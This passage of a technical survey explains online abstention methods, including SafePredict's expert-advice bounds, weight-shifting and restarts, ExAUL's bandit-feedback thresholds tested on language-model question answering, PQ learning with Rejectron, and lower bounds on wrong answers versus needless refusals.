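Here the accepted error rate is the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers.

The proof follows the total weight of the two experts. They start with weights 1 − w_D and w_D, and at each step the algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss). After T steps the dummy's weight is w_D · e^(−ηεT), so the total is at least that much. But the total also shrinks at every step, at a rate that nearly matches SafePredict's own expected loss, w · l + (1 − w) · ε. The mismatch is at most η(1 − ε)² · w(1 − w) per step. Combining the two facts gives

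sum of expected losses ≤ εT + ln(1/w_D)/η + η(1 − ε)² · V\*.

The refusals contribute ε(T − T\*) to the left-hand side. Subtracting this from both sides leaves the expected number of wrong answers on the left and εT\* plus the last two terms on the right. Dividing by T\* and choosing η so that the last two terms are equal gives the bound.

Every step of this proof holds for any list of zeros and ones. The proof for a calibrated threshold used exchangeability to connect the images already seen to the next one. This proof doesn't need exchangeability because it makes no claim about the next image. The expectation is over the algorithm's own choices, which are the only source of randomness. In Kocak and colleagues' model, whoever produces the data may know all the earlier data and answering probabilities, but not which inputs the system answered.

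Kocak and colleagues state the version with a free η for every positive η, but that range is too broad. The limit on the mismatch holds when η(1 − ε) is at most about 1.79, and it can fail when η is very large. With even starting odds, the best η is always small enough for the limit to hold.

Since V\* is never larger than T\*, the excess in the bound is at most 1.53/√T\* for a target of 8% and even starting odds. That is 15 percentage points after 100 expected answers, 4.8 after 1,000 and 1.5 after 10,000. The excess is much smaller if the algorithm is nearly certain at most steps. For example, it is 0.12 points with 4,000 expected answers and a variance V\* of 10.

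The usual analysis of expert advice would give an excess that depends on the length of the stream. With 10,000 inputs and only 100 answers, the excess would be 59 points instead of 15. Dividing by the number of answers again makes the excess larger for a selective system, and Kocak and colleagues needed the variance to limit that increase.

The best η depends on V\*, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess of V\*. Whenever the variance since the last restart exceeds the guess, the algorithm doubles it, lowers η and returns w to its starting value. This procedure multiplies the excess in the bound by about 3.4, so after 10,000 answers the bound guarantees only that the error rate is within 5.2 points of the target.

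### An average that hides a collapse

Suppose again that the target is 8% and the error rate jumps from 4% to 90% after 5,000 steps. The odds of answering depend on the same margin of 200 errors as the pooled error rate in the earlier calculation, so in the basic version with a fixed learning rate, they also take about 244 steps to return to their starting value.

With η = 0.1, the odds at the change are e^20, or nearly 500 million to one. SafePredict therefore answers almost everything for more than 200 steps and then quickly stops. About 220 of its answers after the change are wrong, but its average error over the whole stream still meets the target. Changing η makes the transition sharper or more gradual but does not move its midpoint.

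No system that ever answers can guarantee that its next answer has an error probability below 8% on arbitrary data, because someone who knows the prediction could choose a label that contradicts it. SafePredict can limit the average error rate because past errors make it answer less often. That may be enough for a user who loses a fixed amount per error over several years, but it offers little protection to one who is concerned about the next hundred patients.

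Like the guarantee for a calibrated threshold, this bound applies only to the error rate averaged over all kinds of input, so the error rate on one kind can still be high.

### Letting the system resume

After a long bad period, the basic version has the opposite problem and keeps refusing even once the base predictor has improved. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kocak and colleagues consider a base predictor whose error rate is three times the target for the first half of a stream and half the target for the second. Ideally, the system would refuse throughout the first half and answer throughout the second. With a target of 8% and 10,000 inputs, the base predictor makes 800 more errors in the first half than the target allows. In the second half, each input offsets only 0.04 of an error, so the odds would need 20,000 such inputs to return to their starting value. There are only 5,000,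 so the system refuses almost every input until the end of the stream.

Weight-shifting prevents this. After each ordinary update, the algorithm moves a small fraction α of the refusal probability to the answering probability:

new w = α + (1 − α) × (w from the ordinary update).

The probability of answering then never falls below α. In the example with α = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, it returns to 50% after roughly 450 good steps instead of 20,000. But the system also keeps answering about 3% of the inputs during the bad half, and 24% of those answers are wrong.

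The bound still holds, but ln(1/w_D) becomes ln(1/w_D) + αT + α²T. With even starting odds and α = 5/T, this makes the excess about 2.9 times as large. Users have to choose α in proportion to 1/T, so they need a rough idea of the stream's length. To prove the bound, Kocak and colleagues show that weight-shifting is equivalent to running the original algorithm with 2^T imaginary experts, one for each possible schedule of answering and refusing. One of these experts always refuses, and it replaces the dummy in the proof.

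Weight-shifting helps the system start answering again, but it delays stopping because it lowers the refusal probability a little at every step. In the example where the error rate jumps to 90%, it would lengthen the 244-step delay by about 30 steps. The general algorithm also allows an upper limit on w, which does not affect the bound. Kocak and colleagues set this limit to 1 because they wanted as many answers as possible. A limit slightly below 1 would keep the refusal probability above zero. If the algorithm multiplied w by 0.9999 after every update, again with η = 0.1, it would refuse about 2.6% of inputs during the good period but shorten the delay from 244 steps to about 45, which seems worthwhile for a user who expects sudden changes.

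### Results on simulated errors

To test SafePredict without a real classifier, Kocak and colleagues generated streams of 50,000 random right and wrong predictions. The target error rate was 5%, and the base predictor's error rate alternated between a low and a high value. They compared SafePredict with an oracle that is given the base predictor's true error rate, answers whenever that rate is within the target, and refuses otherwise. The table shows some of the results from their supplement, with error rates converted from multiples of the target.

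| Base predictor's error rate | Oracle answers | Basic version answers | With α = 5/T answers | Basic version's error | Error with α = 5/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% or 25%, five changes | 50.0% | 15.5% | 50.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 2.5% or 25%, ten changes | 54.5% | 8.4% | 51.2% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 4.5% or 10%, ten changes | 54.5% | 5.9% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 4.5% throughout | 100% | 59.2% | 98.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
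| 10% throughout | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 8.3% |

The first row is consistent with a simple calculation of error margins. A good block of 8,333 steps builds up a margin of 208 errors, while a bad block uses up 1,667. If the stream starts with a good block, the basic version should answer throughout that block and for about 1,040 more steps, then stop and never resume. It would therefore answer 19% of the stream, which is close to the reported 15.5% after subtracting early refusals. With weight-shifting, the system resumes in every good block. It answers slightly more often than the oracle because it also answers some inputs in the bad blocks.

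The third row is harder because the error rate in good blocks is only just below the target, so the margin grows slowly during each good block. Even with weight-shifting, the system answers about half as often as the oracle. In the fourth row, the base predictor meets the target throughout, yet the basic version refuses about 20,400 inputs, so the number of refusals can be finite and still large.

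In the last row, the base predictor is always too unreliable, and the error rate on the few answers that SafePredict gives exceeds the target by more than 3 points. This is consistent with the bound with the doubling procedure, which allows an excess of up to 29 points for the roughly 350 answers that the basic version gives. Kocak and colleagues generated only one stream for each setting, so small differences between the entries may be due to chance.

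The same thing happened with the Reuters news articles, where the neural network never reached the 5% target. SafePredict refused nearly all of the 10,000 articles, which is the useful result here. The expected number of answers was 16.44, and their error rate was well above the target. With so few answers and α = 5/T, the bound allows an excess of more than 100 percentage points even if the best learning rate is known, so any error rate would satisfy it.

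### Adding a confidence threshold

SafePredict keeps its guarantee when the data change but, unlike a confidence threshold, cannot separate easy inputs from hard ones. Kocak and colleagues therefore also ran the two in sequence, with the confidence threshold first. If an input's confidence is too low, SafePredict refuses it and leaves w unchanged. Otherwise, SafePredict answers or refuses as usual.

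For SafePredict, the base predictor is now the forest or network together with its threshold. The bound needs no assumption about the base predictor, so it also applies to this combination. The system also needs fewer labels, because it can ignore every input the threshold refuses. It still needs the label of every input the threshold accepts, even if SafePredict then refuses to answer.

The threshold affects how quickly the combination begins to answer freely. In the digit example, a threshold of 0.5 gives an error rate of 7.5%, so the margin grows by 0.005 per accepted image. At 0.7, the error rate is 3% and the margin grows by 0.05 per accepted image. A higher threshold therefore reduces SafePredict's early refusals, although the threshold itself rejects more images. After the data distribution changes, however, the larger margin takes longer to use up.

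Kocak and colleagues report that the combination met the target throughout and, before the first label change, answered almost as often as the threshold alone. After the changes it refused much more often, because the threshold kept accepting predictions that were now wrong. The evidence again comes only from plots of running averages.

Refusing does not repair a network that still predicts the old labels, so SafePredict has to keep refusing. In one version, Kocak and colleagues therefore treat frequent refusals as a sign that the old data are out of date. In their 2017 experiments, the system discarded all data from before the latest 100 examples if, among those examples, SafePredict had refused more than half of the predictions that the threshold accepted. The revised rule, which requires stronger evidence, restarts the network and the threshold on the latest 200 examples when the average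 answering probability over those examples falls below 1%.

In the plots, this version answered more often after the changes than the combination without restarts and still met the target. Kocak and colleagues consider it the best of the methods they tested. It can discard data freely because the bound holds for any sequence of errors, including those of a network retrained on only 200 examples. A mistaken restart leads to extra refusals but doesn't break the guarantee. However, a restart happens only after SafePredict has already refused a great deal, so it comes after most of the wrong answers.

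### Learning only from the answers given

SafePredict needs the true labels of inputs it refused, which a deployed system may never receive. For example, a chatbot that says it doesn't know gets no feedback on whether its withheld answer was right. ExAUL, the method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, only needs feedback on whether the answers it gave were right, such as a user's thumbs up or down, but it still needs this after every answer. Like SafePredict, it makes no assumption about how the data arise, but it requires that nobody know its random choice for the current question in advance.

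ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 confidence thresholds. For every question, it draws one threshold with probability proportional to its weight and answers if the model's score reaches that threshold. The highest threshold is above every possible score, so drawing it always leads to a refusal, as with SafePredict's dummy. The loss for each threshold is a weighted average of Angelopoulos's loss, with refusals assigned a loss of ε, and a small extra penalty for refusing, which encourages the system to answer.

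An answer gives information about many thresholds. Suppose the score is 0.8, the algorithm draws a threshold of 0.5 and the user marks the answer as wrong. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same wrong answer, so the algorithm can update all of them. If it draws 0.9 instead, it refuses and gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. The loss is still known for every threshold above 0.8, because they would all have refused too. Because low thresholds are sometimes unlikely to be drawn, the algorithm divides each observed loss by the sum of the probability of observing it and a small constant, which prevents extreme values.

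Sharing feedback in this way tightens the bound on extra loss. For a standard method that updates only the threshold it drew, the bound grows like √(T · H · ln H), where H is the number of thresholds. For ExAUL, it grows like √(T · ln H), the same order as for a method that sees every label.

The resulting bound on the error rate holds with high probability, whereas SafePredict's holds only in expectation. It is still loose, however. With 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds, a 5% chance of failure and half of the questions answered, it allows an accepted error rate up to 14.4 percentage points above the target.

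In one set of experiments, the language models GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B answered 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 10%. Some question streams were steady, meaning that each question came from Natural Questions with a fixed probability. In the others, all the TriviaQA questions came first.

| Share of Natural Questions | GPT-5.4, steady mix | GPT-5.4, one change | Llama, steady mix | Llama, one change |
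|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 12.4% |

The accepted error rate exceeded the target in most of the streams where hard questions were the majority. The largest excess came in a steady stream, where the data are exchangeable. It arose because the algorithm had not moved far enough towards high thresholds after 60,000 questions, not because the distribution changed. The error rate also differed greatly between datasets, at about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, and the guarantee covers only the average over both.

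In another test, a language model acting as a hostile user saw the system's past decisions and chose questions to cause errors. It began with only hard questions, which made the system refuse more, and then mixed in easy ones. ExAUL kept the error rate below the 20% target. In a friendlier simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without refusals. The feedback in the TriviaQA and Natural Questions tests came from a smaller language model, which agreed with human judges on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. The bound assumes this feedback is correct, so it limits how many answers the smaller model marks as wrong rather than how many are actually wrong.

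ExAUL's error bound is relative to the best single threshold for the entire stream. As with the basic version of SafePredict, this bound does not ensure that the system resumes answering quickly when the model improves. It also does not limit the error rate just after a change.

### Using unlabelled inputs from the new distribution

In PQ learning, the system has labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a distribution Q, and must decide which inputs from Q to answer. PQ learning assumes that the same rule labels both sets, but it places no limits on how the inputs may change, so Q may contain inputs that never occur under P. Goel and colleagues, who build on this approach, credit it to Goldwasser and others in 2020.

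The original algorithm, Rejectron, produces a classifier and a set of inputs that the classifier can safely answer. It guarantees that the classifier rarely refuses inputs from P and rarely answers inputs from Q incorrectly. Either part alone would be easy to achieve, the first by never refusing and the second by always refusing.

Goel and colleagues extend the approach to sequences of actions using the disagreement test described earlier, in which the system stops when another policy that fits the training data disagrees with the one in use. The correct policy is unknown, so the system cannot check directly where its own policy departs from it. They show that the system can instead check against a small random set of K candidate policies. Suppose someone draws a challenger policy and K checker policies from the same distribution. By symmetry, the probability that the challenger disagrees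 with the policy in use before any checker does is at most 1/(K + 1), or at most 1% with 99 checkers. A standard result about two-player games then implies that some distribution of checkers achieves this bound against every possible challenger.

The symmetry here is exchangeability among policies rather than data. The algorithm can ensure it because it draws the policies itself. The guarantee for Q still relies on exchangeable data in a narrower sense, since Goel and colleagues assume that the unlabelled recordings are independent draws from the new environment in which the system will operate. If the environment changes again, the user needs new recordings.

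This approach could work well for the post office that starts to receive letters as well as digits. Many classifiers agree on every digit in the calibration data but disagree about whether a B is an 8 or a 3, so the system would refuse the B even if the forest gave it a high score. The approach fails completely for the relabelled digits, because the images have not changed and the system still answers with the old labels.

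Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study an online version of the problem with two possible labels. An adversary may insert any number of arbitrary inputs into a stream of independent draws from an unknown distribution, whereas most theories of corrupted data limit the share of corrupted inputs. The system does not know which inputs are genuine. It may refuse inserted inputs without penalty, but refusing a genuine one counts as a needless refusal. Yu and Blanchard also cover the case in which the system sees a label only after answering. They still assume that one fixed rule, from a known and sufficiently simple class, labels every input, including the inserted ones.

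Their algorithm makes the shares of wrong answers and needless refusals approach zero as the stream grows, at least when the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the system's answers, the proof needs a more restricted class of rules. They also prove that for some simple classes, no algorithm can make both numbers very small. For any c between 0 and 1, every algorithm faces some sequence of T inputs on which, in expectation, it makes at least T^c/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1−c)/2 needless refusals. With 10,000 inputs and c = 3/4, an algorithm that makes fewer than 5 needless refusals in expectation on every sequence must therefore make at least 31 wrong answers in expectation on some sequence, even though the labelling rule never changes.
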